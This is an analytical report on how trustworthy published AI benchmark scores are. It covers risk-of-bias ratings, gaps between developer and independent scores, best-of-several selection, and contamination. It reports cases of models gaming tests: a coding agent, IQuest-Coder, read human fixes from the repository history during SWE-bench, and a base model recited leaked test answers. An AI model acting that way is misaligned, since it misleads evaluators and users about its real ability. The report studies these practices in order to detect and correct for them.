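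Four physicians tried the tool on 16 studies, with two rating each study. They agreed on 86.1% of the ratings, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.70. Agreement was worst on how researchers had selected the model's answers for assessment, with a kappa of 0.30. This is a concern for benchmark reports because keeping the best of several attempts is an obvious way to raise a score. The trial was also small, and two of the four physicians had served on the panel.

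Other frameworks rate the benchmark instead of the report. *BetterBench* (2024) assesses benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from interviews and the literature. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists ways in which a benchmark can mislead, assumes the worst about each, and lowers the assessed risk where the benchmark's makers have taken precautions. These frameworks would give every report on a benchmark the same rating, so an analyst cannot use them to decide which of two conflicting reports to trust more. NAAIMES (2026) advises third-party evaluators on running automated tests, which can help define good practice, but it is not a rating tool.

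### A proposed table

The following table is an original proposal. Its three ratings come from Cochrane and some of its questions come from the Alberta tool, but no expert panel has reviewed the table and no one has measured how well raters would agree when using it.

| Domain | Questions for the rater | Low | Unclear | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Who ran the test and who paid? Who gains from a high or low score? | No tie to the developer or a rival, and freedom to publish | Unknown ties or payments | The developer or a rival ran it |
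| Contamination | Could the model have met the questions or answers, in training or during the test? | Private questions, or questions newer than the training data | Public questions and no convincing check | Evidence of exposure |
| Choice of results | Did the evaluator fix the benchmark, metric and number of runs beforehand, and publish everything? | A fixed list, with results for every model | No statement either way | Evidence of picking the best of several results |
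| Evaluation setup | What were the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget? | Full details and the same rules for every model | Missing details | Tuning on the test questions, or a breach of the benchmark's rules |
| Grading | Who or what marks the answers? How do refusals and crashes count? | Public automatic grading and a stated rule for failures | Unknown grader, or an AI judge that nobody has checked | Known errors that help or hurt this model |
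| Released model | Did the evaluator test what users get? | A named public version with its normal safeguards | Unknown version or safeguards | A different version or different safeguards |

The table rates an item "unclear", never "high", when details are missing, because an evaluator can run a careful test and describe it badly. Full details don't guarantee a rating of "low" either. The Alberta tool's developers point out that a study can report everything meticulously and still have a serious flaw.

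They would probably object to the evaluator domain. Their first version included conflict of interest as a domain, but the panel later voted unanimously to move it to a list of additional considerations, reasoning that a financial interest predicts bias but is not a mechanism of bias. A company with a financial interest still has to act on it, by choosing a favourable prompt or withholding a bad run, and other domains cover those choices.

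The argument works when raters can see the choices. With benchmark reports they mostly can't, so the evaluator's interest is sometimes the best evidence available about the choices they can't see. The 2022 method ranks studies without adding up their ratings, so keeping interest as a domain does not count the same problem twice. However carefully a developer worked, though, its report can't outrank an independent one that has a better rating for this domain. If the developer's report is better documented, neither outranks the other. The rater should also note whether the evaluator's interest favors higher scores, as a developer's does, or lower ones, as a rival's does.

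The choice of results is hard to rate from outside the company. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 AI companies highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one company's releases, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A company may have highlighted one of these benchmarks because it was new or specialised, or because the model did well on it. A rater cannot tell which from the published results alone, and would need the list of tests that the company ran but did not report.

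Unlike the other domains, contamination depends mainly on the model and the benchmark, so every report on the same pair will usually get the same rating. A high-risk rating is a reason to be cautious about all of the scores, but it doesn't help readers choose among them.

The rating in the last domain depends on what the reader wants to know. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocks some questions about biology and cybersecurity, which an older model, Opus 4.8, can then answer instead. Vals AI, an evaluation company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond with this fallback switched on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score was 93.18% with the fallback and about 56% if every refusal counted as a failure. The first figure measures the two models combined, and the second measures Fable 5 alone with its safeguards on. Neither figure is biased as a measure of that system, so the rater has to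 decide which system the reader is asking about before giving a rating.

### Rating three reports on Claude Fable 5

The example concerns how well Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, works for a customer who has the fallback switched on. Two of the three reports give scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 84.3 from Anthropic itself and 80.52 from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*. The third is Artificial Analysis's score of 53 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. An analyst could not pool it with the other two, but it shows how a second independent evaluator's report would be rated and what changes with the benchmark.

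| Domain | Anthropic, Terminal-Bench | Vals AI, Terminal-Bench | Artificial Analysis, Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | High | Unclear | Unclear |
| Contamination | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Choice of results | Unclear | Low | Low |
| Evaluation setup | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Grading | Low | Low | Unclear |
| Released model | Unclear | Low | Low |

Anthropic gets "high" for the evaluator because it built the model. The other two are companies, and a rater would need to know whether they sell to AI developers. Both get "low" for choice of results because they run a standing list of benchmarks on many models, which leaves them little room to pick favourable tests.

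The setup ratings could improve with more information. Agentpedia, a secondary site that deserves little weight, names Anthropic's scaffold as mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists settings for the model's successor, including maximum effort and a limit of 128,000 output tokens, but gives the temperature only as "Default". Neither source gives enough detail to repeat the test it describes.

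Both Terminal-Bench reports get a "low" risk-of-bias rating for grading because the benchmark checks each task with automatic tests. Many answers on Humanity's Last Exam are short text, and evaluators often use another AI model to mark them, so its grading rating stays "unclear" until someone checks that model's marking.

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both tested the released model through the public service, with the fallback on. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks across its main set of benchmarks, while Anthropic reports it in under 5% of sessions in ordinary use. Anthropic tested the model before launch, and outsiders cannot confirm that the version and safeguards were the same. Agentpedia puts fallback at 20.9% of Anthropic's Terminal-Bench trials. If the question were about Fable 5 without the fallback, all three reports would rate "high" in this domain.

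The ratings are mostly unclear, but they are enough to rank the two reports. Vals AI's report does at least as well as Anthropic's in every domain, so the method's ranking rule makes its q at least as high. Suppose τ is 5 points and each score has a standard error of 4 points, about what a test with 90 tasks would give. If the two q values can be anything from 0.1 to 0.95, the pooled score lies between 81.0 and 83.8. The ranking halves this range by lowering the upper bound to 82.4, the plain average of the two scores, because Anthropic's report can never get the larger weight. In the rituximab analysis, comparing the trials across domains narrowed the range much less.

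These bounds still assume that bias is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. If contamination has inflated both scores, the true value could lie below 81.0.

### Does the public record allow such ratings?

The largest public collection of evaluation results probably has too little detail to fill in a full table for most reports. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues in the EvalEval Coalition, a research community, built Evaluation Cards, a website and database that records who published each score and what they disclosed about the test. Much of its data comes through *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared file format and repository for evaluation results that covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in June 2026.

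The June figures for Evaluation Cards use different denominators, which makes them easy to misread.

| Finding, June 2026 | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting missing | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) | Combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Scores from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 | Pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores more than 5% apart | 94 of 181 (51.9%) | Groups in which several organisations reported the same metric |

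For agentic benchmarks, the basic settings included the temperature, the answer length, the plan the agent followed, and the limits on its work. The researchers found neither the plan nor the limits in any record.

The conflict rate of about half in the last row applies only to the 181 groups, a tiny part of the collection, and not to all benchmark scores. About 900 pairs had scores from several parties, and 7.2% of those, or roughly 65, diverged by more than the threshold. This rate is much lower because most of these pairs had no matching metric to compare.

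Some divergences may also come from matching errors. In the paper's own example, Hugging Face reports a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with about 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may well have tested different models. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the database can exaggerate disagreement by merging benchmarks with ambiguous names, and merging different models could have the same effect.

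Missing settings can partly be explained in a similar way. Some records come from leaderboards, and a program that copies a leaderboard may collect the score without the settings in a linked paper. The database then shows a blank even though the evaluator published them. Developers' disclosure averages exactly 0.0% across 180 pairs, which suggests that developers left settings out and that the collection process may also have missed some. A rater should look for the original document before writing "unclear".

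A newer snapshot, from November 2026, looks better. On the home page of Evaluation Cards, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, at least one setup item is undisclosed for 78% of 134,652 combinations. Output length is missing for 77% and the settings that control word choice for 76%. Developers account for 8% of the combinations and third parties for the rest. Scores from different parties diverge in 21% of the cases compared.

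The definition changed between the two figures, so the fall from 96.5% to 78% does not show that reporting has improved. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight setup items, including the scaffold and its version, the number of attempts and the set of test questions. It counts an item as disclosed if any one of several fields is filled in, so a record no longer needs to give the temperature if it gives another setting that affects word choice. It also skips items that do not, or may not, apply to a test.

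These eight items would supply most of what the setup domain needs, and the database already records whether the developer ran the test. It covers other domains less well. Contamination appears only in free-text notes, although the database's builders plan to add a field for it. Preregistration (publishing a plan before the test) would help a rater judge the choice of results, but its field was empty for every benchmark in June. For now, a rater would have to investigate those domains by hand for each report, and would often rate them "unclear".

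Evaluation Cards already pools scores by showing the median on its summary page when a model has several results on a benchmark, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*. For the two Terminal-Bench scores, the median would be 82.4, the top of the range that the ratings allow.

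## How much higher are developers' scores than independent ones?

Anthropic's score for Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 3.8 points higher than Vals AI's. A single matched pair like this is weak evidence about developers in general, since chance or a different scaffold could produce a gap of that size in either direction. Averaging over many pairs removes most of the chance error and shows whether developers' scores tend to be higher or lower than independent ones. They seem to be higher, by about 1 point on a simple multiple-choice test and about 5 points across a mixed set of benchmarks, though only part of that difference is bias.

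### 194 matched pairs

The 5-point figure comes from SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026). To measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, Sam Donahue, a fellow in SPAR's AI safety research programme, compared developers' scores with independent ones. Across 194 matched pairs on 15 benchmarks, the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

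SPAR's *How We Built This* explains how developer-reported scores were matched with independent ones. Most of the independent scores came from Artificial Analysis (5,031). Most of the developer-reported ones came from LLM Stats (2,315), a website that collects them from papers and announcements. Epoch AI's database added 353 scores, some of each kind. The same model often has different names in different sources, such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "gpt-5-high", so a language model grouped the names and gave each match a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below 0.85, the program repeated the query three times with increasing randomness and accepted the match only if all three answers agreed. It matched benchmark names in the same way and kept different editions of a test separate. It then checked whether the developer and the independent evaluator had used the same evaluation setup.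 This process produced 194 pairs of developer-reported and independent scores from about 7,700 scores.

The setup check is the weakest step because developers disclose so little about their settings. When settings were missing, a language model judged whether the setups matched, so some of the 5-point gap probably reflects real differences between setups. Donahue's own audit lists 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning variants of models and arbitrary thresholds for outliers.

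The gaps also vary widely. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.78 points, so with 194 pairs, the individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If they followed a normal distribution, the developer's score would be lower in about a third of pairs. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, sampling error would account for only about a tenth of this variance. The rest must come from setups, biases, smaller tests and matching errors. Subtracting 5 points from an individual developer-reported score would therefore be a poor correction.

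The calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they probably aren't, because several share a benchmark or a developer. Suppose the pairs are spread evenly over the 15 benchmarks and gaps on the same benchmark have a correlation of 0.1. The standard error then grows by about half, and the interval widens to roughly 2.7 to 7.3, which still excludes zero.

A harder problem is that the project's own pages conflict. The methodology page gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond, with 83.7% from the developer and 83.5% from Artificial Analysis, and calls this gap of 0.2 points typical of the overall mean, which can't be right if the mean is 5.0. The site describes the distribution as skewed to the right, so the median gap could be much smaller than the mean, but the page refers to the mean. The sentence may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis. Other figures also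 differ between pages. *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.13 for the difference between American and Chinese developers, while the front page gives 0.29. The 5.0 is best treated as provisional until someone reruns the analysis.

Matched pairs are also an unusual sample, because few scores have been reported by a second party. A developer that expects an outside test has a reason to be careful, so the gap could be larger for scores that nobody has checked. We can't test this with Reuel and colleagues' counts of divergences, which don't show whose score is higher.

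### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI made a smaller and cleaner comparison. For each developer, it took the best model it had tested on GPQA Diamond and compared the developer's score with its own. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
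| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each gap by its standard error and found no significant difference for any model. It concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. The data rule out large inflation on this benchmark, but not small inflation. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a gap has to reach 4.9 points to be significant, so a developer that added 2 points to every score would nearly always pass the test.

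Averaging the gaps gives a more sensitive test. The mean is +0.7 points, with a 95% interval of −1.2 to 2.5 based on Epoch AI's standard errors. The Mistral score doesn't really belong in the average, because Mistral never reported a score and Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. Without it, the mean is +1.1 points, with an interval of −0.9 to 3.1.

Even these intervals are probably too wide. Epoch AI's standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of the benchmark's 198 questions, but the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so that uncertainty largely cancels in the gap. The seven remaining gaps have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, far less than standard errors of 2 to 3 points would suggest. An interval based on that standard deviation runs from 0.2 to 2.1 points, which weakly suggests a real gap of about a point. But this result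 depends on excluding Mistral, since including it changes the interval to −0.7 to 2.0 points.

Other evidence suggests that gaps on GPQA Diamond are small. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model and reproduced DeepSeek's own score (CAISI, 2026). If the gap on this benchmark is about 1 point and Donahue's average of 5 is right, the gaps on some other benchmarks must be well above 5. This is plausible because testers have few decisions to make on a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond, whereas to test coding agents they must choose a scaffold, a time limit and a token budget.

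### Generous setups

A developer can choose the prompt, tools and budget that suit its model, while an independent evaluator usually runs every model the same way.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) measures one part of this effect for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search or compare documents. It compares each model's published score on a task with the scores the same model gets from a range of plausible prompts. Most models had published scores above the median of that range. If developers had picked prompts arbitrarily, about half would have been above it. The researchers call this "prompt hacking" but point out that it needn't be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development. The developer may also have intended people to use that prompt, in which case the higher score fairly describes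 the product.

Independent evaluators' methods can also produce low scores. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. A matched pair with CAISI as the independent evaluator would therefore show a gap on this benchmark even if the developer had tested its model in an ordinary way.

### The best of several attempts

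Suppose a developer runs a benchmark N times and publishes the highest score. If the runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of s points, the published score is too high by an average of

c_N × s

where c_N is the expected maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

s should include only the variation between attempts. In the earlier example of a model that averages 85% on GPQA Diamond, repeating the test moves the score by only about 1.1 points, because the questions stay the same. If the developer also tries different setups whose true scores vary by 3 points, s becomes √(1.1² + 3²), or about 3.2.

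| Attempts (N) | c_N | Average excess, identical reruns (s = 1.1) | Average excess, different setups (s = 3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.1 | 6.0 |

Choosing the best of ten different setups is enough to produce a gap as large as Donahue's average. Most of that gap would remain in a rerun, because luck makes up only about 12% of the variance between these attempts, or about 0.6 of the 4.9 points. The other 4.3 points come from choosing a setup that works better, and an outsider who copied that setup would get them too. As with a tuned scaffold, whether they count as bias depends on the reader's question.

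Luck matters more on short tests. With 30 questions instead of 198, identical reruns of a model would vary by 2.9 points, and the best of ten would be 4.4 points too high.

Developers can also count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The model in the example always answers 80% of the questions correctly and gets another 10% right half the time. With ten attempts per question, it would solve nearly all of that 10% at least once and score about 90%, a gain of 5 points, compared with 1.7 from publishing the best of ten whole runs. A score based on several attempts per question is legitimate if the developer labels it, but nobody should pool it with single-attempt scores. A related method takes the most common answer from many attempts. Epoch AI looked for signs of this in the eight GPQA Diamond scores and found none.

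The same effect, which economists call the winner's curse, distorts leaderboards, because the model at the top is partly there by luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show that luck raises the leader's score by about δ/√n on average, where n is the number of tasks and δ depends on how many models are closely matched and how strongly their results are correlated. Halving this excess therefore takes four times as many tasks. They estimate the excess by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks, ranking the models again on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then rescale the result because the samples contain fewer tasks than the benchmark.

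Xu and colleagues estimated the excess at 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 entries tied for the lead with 79.2%, and the researchers attribute 0.9 points of that score to luck. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. When the researchers used half the tasks to pick a winner and the other half to score it again, their correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

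A developer may choose between several versions of a model by comparing their scores on a benchmark. The version it picks will tend to suit those particular questions. An independent evaluator who uses the same questions will reproduce the inflated score, so the gap between the two scores in a matched pair will be close to zero.

We don't know how often developers select in these ways, because they rarely disclose the runs they discard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI industry in which each company always publishes its highest score so far. This behavior is an assumption that the simulation doesn't test.

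### Publishing only the favourable benchmarks

A developer's scores can each be accurate but together overstate a model's ability. CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a recent example. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which CAISI had committed to in advance, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

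The individual results show the same pattern. In CAISI's tests, V4 was 1 point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark in DeepSeek's report. It was 14 to 17 points behind on three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not featured, which cover abstract puzzles, translating software between programming languages, and cybersecurity. CAISI found something similar for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had built.

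Selective reporting may not fully explain the gap. Two of the three benchmarks on which V4 did badly were not public, so contamination of the public ones could also have contributed. CAISI also has an interest in the results, because it is a US government body comparing Chinese models with American ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for the same pattern across many developers. Their statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the score as

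score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The researchers compared nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had publicised a result with ten on which none had, all created in 2024 or later. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group, and the estimates were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. This gap equals two to three months of improvement at the paper's estimated rate of progress, 0.55 units a year. For a model scoring about 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, it is about 3 percentage points.

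To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the difference between the halves. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the difference is not statistically significant. The test has little power with 19 benchmarks. It also groups them coarsely, because a benchmark counts as publicised for every developer if any one of them has ever reported a score on it. Google DeepMind funded the study and employs two of its five authors.

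The equation also implies that the test can detect inflation only if some models gain more from it than others. To put both groups on the same scale, the researchers included one common benchmark in each and fixed its difficulty at zero. Suppose all developers had inflated their scores on the other publicised benchmarks by the same amount in capability units. The statistical model would fit those scores just as well by treating the benchmarks as easier (a lower D), and every C would stay almost exactly where it was. The null result is therefore weak evidence against a bias that all developers share.

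Selective reporting is a smaller problem for an analyst who pools scores on a single benchmark than for readers who judge a model's overall ability from the benchmarks its developer chose. Suppose a developer runs GPQA Diamond once and publishes the score only if it is above the model's true average on those questions. The published score would be too high by 0.8 × 1.1, or about 0.9 points, on average.

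### Testing a version that users never get

The gap can be large when the tested model differs from the released one. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a ranking near the top of LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The released version ranked outside the top 30 when LMArena added it. LMArena's ratings come from votes, so this gap can't be averaged with gaps in percentage points.

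In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power and an earlier version of the problem set, and the released model was not the one it had tested in December. Each of these differences could account for part of the gap of about 15 percentage points.

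Both cases became famous because their gaps were so large, so they are a bad guide to the usual gap. But they show that the distribution of gaps has a long upper tail, and Donahue's data are skewed in the same direction.

### What medicine has found about sponsors

Drug companies fund many trials of their own products, and researchers have studied the effects for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane. It found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer had results favouring its product 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard risk-of-bias ratings and did better on blinding, so the review concluded that there is an industry bias those ratings can't explain. This supports giving the evaluator's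 interest its own domain in the table for benchmark reports.

A simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored studies can mislead, because companies may sponsor trials of drugs that they already expect to work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same combination of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than its competitor Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

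Across all the trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, with an average effect of about 0.52 standard deviations instead of 0.35. Most of the difference arose because companies were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. The difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller for trials registered in advance. The trials' designs and patients did not explain it.

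Like a drug company, a developer testing its own model profits from a good result and decides which results to publish and which competitors to compare against. But a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so a company can't run twenty and keep the best. A developer can often repeat a benchmark within hours, and can adjust the model between attempts. Drug trials also have protections that benchmark runs mostly lack, such as blinding and advance registration. But outsiders can check a benchmark score far more cheaply than a trial, which makes a badly inflated score riskier to publish.

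These differences make it unwise to apply the 49% to benchmarks, but the finding about publication partly applies. If a developer doesn't publish a benchmark result, that result can't be paired with an independent one, so averages like Donahue's leave out selective publication, the mechanism that mattered most in Oostrom's trials.

### When the independent score is wrong too

The gap between a developer's score and an independent one measures the developer's bias only if the independent score is unbiased. Hosting failures and tight token budgets lower independent scores, so the gap overstates the developer's bias. Commercial ties can raise independent scores. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that Scale AI evaluated models from OpenAI and Cohere while both companies were its customers. Such an evaluator may also sell training data to the developers it ranks.

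Bansal and Maini simulated how scores could be biased even if everyone acted in good faith. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for two evaluation companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new questions. Claude chose the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o chose that copy only 49.3% of the time. These judgments were matters of taste, and the effect should be much weaker on benchmarks with fixed answers. Where the effect occurs, it raises the independent score along with the developer's, which hides part of the bias.

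Contamination can also raise both the developer's score and the independent one without necessarily changing the gap between them, on any kind of benchmark. A model that learned the answers in training will give them to every evaluator who uses the same questions.

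## What does contamination do to a score, and can a second evaluator see it?

Contamination raises a score because the model recalls or looks up some of the answers instead of working them out. Rerunning the same questions usually reproduces the inflated score, so researchers look for the inflation by writing new questions, comparing results across benchmarks, or checking the test and the model's output for leaks. These methods can reveal a problem, but they rarely measure how many points it added to the score.

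### How answers reach a model

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports direct evidence of this in base models, which continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of them was in its input. It also reproduced a typo, "examble", in one programming problem.

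If only exact matches of question, options and answer are counted, ERNIE produced 80% of GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science) and 35% of GPQA-Main, the larger set that GPQA Diamond comes from. DeepSeek's V4-Flash base model produced under 1% of GSM8K and nothing from the other two. DeepSeek's training data could still contain benchmark items, because the method finds only what a model happens to write out.

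Developers can delete training text that exactly matches a benchmark, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this misses paraphrases, online discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic questions that resemble the originals. It is hard to say which of these count as contamination, because a model may learn a useful skill from similar problems but only the answer from a reworded test question.

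A model with tools can also find answers during the test. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the test environment contained each project's full version history, including the later human fix, and the model read the solutions there. Web access can also expose answers. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran 40 web searches about 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In 35 of the searches, the top ten results included a page linked to the task, and in seven, the solution was directly reachable.

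### A formula for the inflation

Suppose a model would answer a proportion p of the questions correctly without contamination. A share c of the questions has leaked, and the model gets those right at a rate m. If the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, its score is

(1 − c)p + cm = p + c(m − p)

With p = 0.70, c = 0.2 and m = 0.95, the score is 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75, so contamination adds 5 points. The next table keeps c and m the same and changes p.

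| Clean accuracy (p) | Contaminated score | Inflation in points | Inflation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 9 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The inflation shrinks as p approaches m because a strong model would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. An analyst therefore can't correct every model by subtracting the same amount, whether in points or in log-odds. Contamination also makes models look more alike. Two models with clean accuracies of 0.70 and 0.90, for example, would have contaminated scores only 16 points apart instead of 20.

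The value of m need not be close to 1. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on clean data plus three copies of every question in six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, 10.8 points more than a version trained on clean data alone. This score equals m because every question had leaked (c = 1). The model therefore still failed almost half of the questions it had trained on.

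The results for ERNIE allow rough estimates of c, p and m. Besides the ordinary scores, Qin and colleagues calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked question as wrong. Dividing the Anti-Hack score by 1 − c gives the model's accuracy on the unleaked questions, an estimate of p. Dividing the drop from the ordinary score to the Anti-Hack score by c gives m.

| Benchmark | Leaked share (c) | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Estimated p | Estimated m | Inflation in points |
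|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50.2 | 76.1 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86.5 | 92.4 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 1.3 |

GPQA-Main has the smallest leaked share of the three but the largest score inflation. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE could write out most of the test, but this barely raised its score because it also answered 71 of the 73 unleaked questions correctly.

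The Anti-Hack score overcorrects. It subtracts 74 points from ERNIE's GSM8K score, which would be right only if ERNIE could not have solved any of the leaked problems by itself. Across the 20 benchmarks in the study, it lowers ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves the model from first to last among the four tested. Scoring only the unleaked questions lowers the average by about 1 point, to 84.2, and ERNIE stays first. That correction is probably too small, since ERNIE may have trained on questions that it didn't write out. The gap between the two corrected averages shows that the leaked share gives little information about inflation without m and p.

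### Why a rerun reproduces the inflation

If contamination raises a model's score from 70% to 75%, the developer will report about 75%. An independent laboratory running the same questions will also get about 75%, because the answers are stored in the model and not in the developer's setup. The two scores will differ only by chance, although both are about 5 points too high. A third or fourth laboratory would get the same result.

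This bias comes from the model and the benchmark, so all reports of the same model's score on that benchmark share it. Averaging more reports therefore cannot reduce it, and comparing evaluators' scores cannot measure it. The gaps of about 1 point that Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond would look the same whether the models had memorised none of the questions or a fifth of them.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI ran other companies' models on GSM8K with one standard prompt. Several families of models still did better on GSM8K than on new problems of the same kind, so changing the evaluator and the prompt had not removed the advantage.

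Answers that a model finds during the test are different, because its access to them depends on the evaluation setup. On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI describes blocking network access and deleting all version history later than the bug report. A model that copies fixes from that history would score lower in this setup than in one that leaves them in place, so a second evaluator could expose the problem. These precautions don't prevent a model from using a fix it learned in training. If several evaluators copy the same faulty environment, their scores will share its error.

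### Testing with fresh questions

The most direct way to estimate p is to write new questions of the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K. Human annotators wrote the new problems without using a language model, and the researchers matched the two sets on estimated number of solution steps and size of the answer.

They also checked whether the new problems matched GSM8K's. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

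Other models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Under the formula, the strong models may have had clean training data (c near 0), or they may have been good enough at arithmetic that leaks hardly mattered (p near m). Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. So a fresh test can show that a score is about right without showing that the training data were clean.

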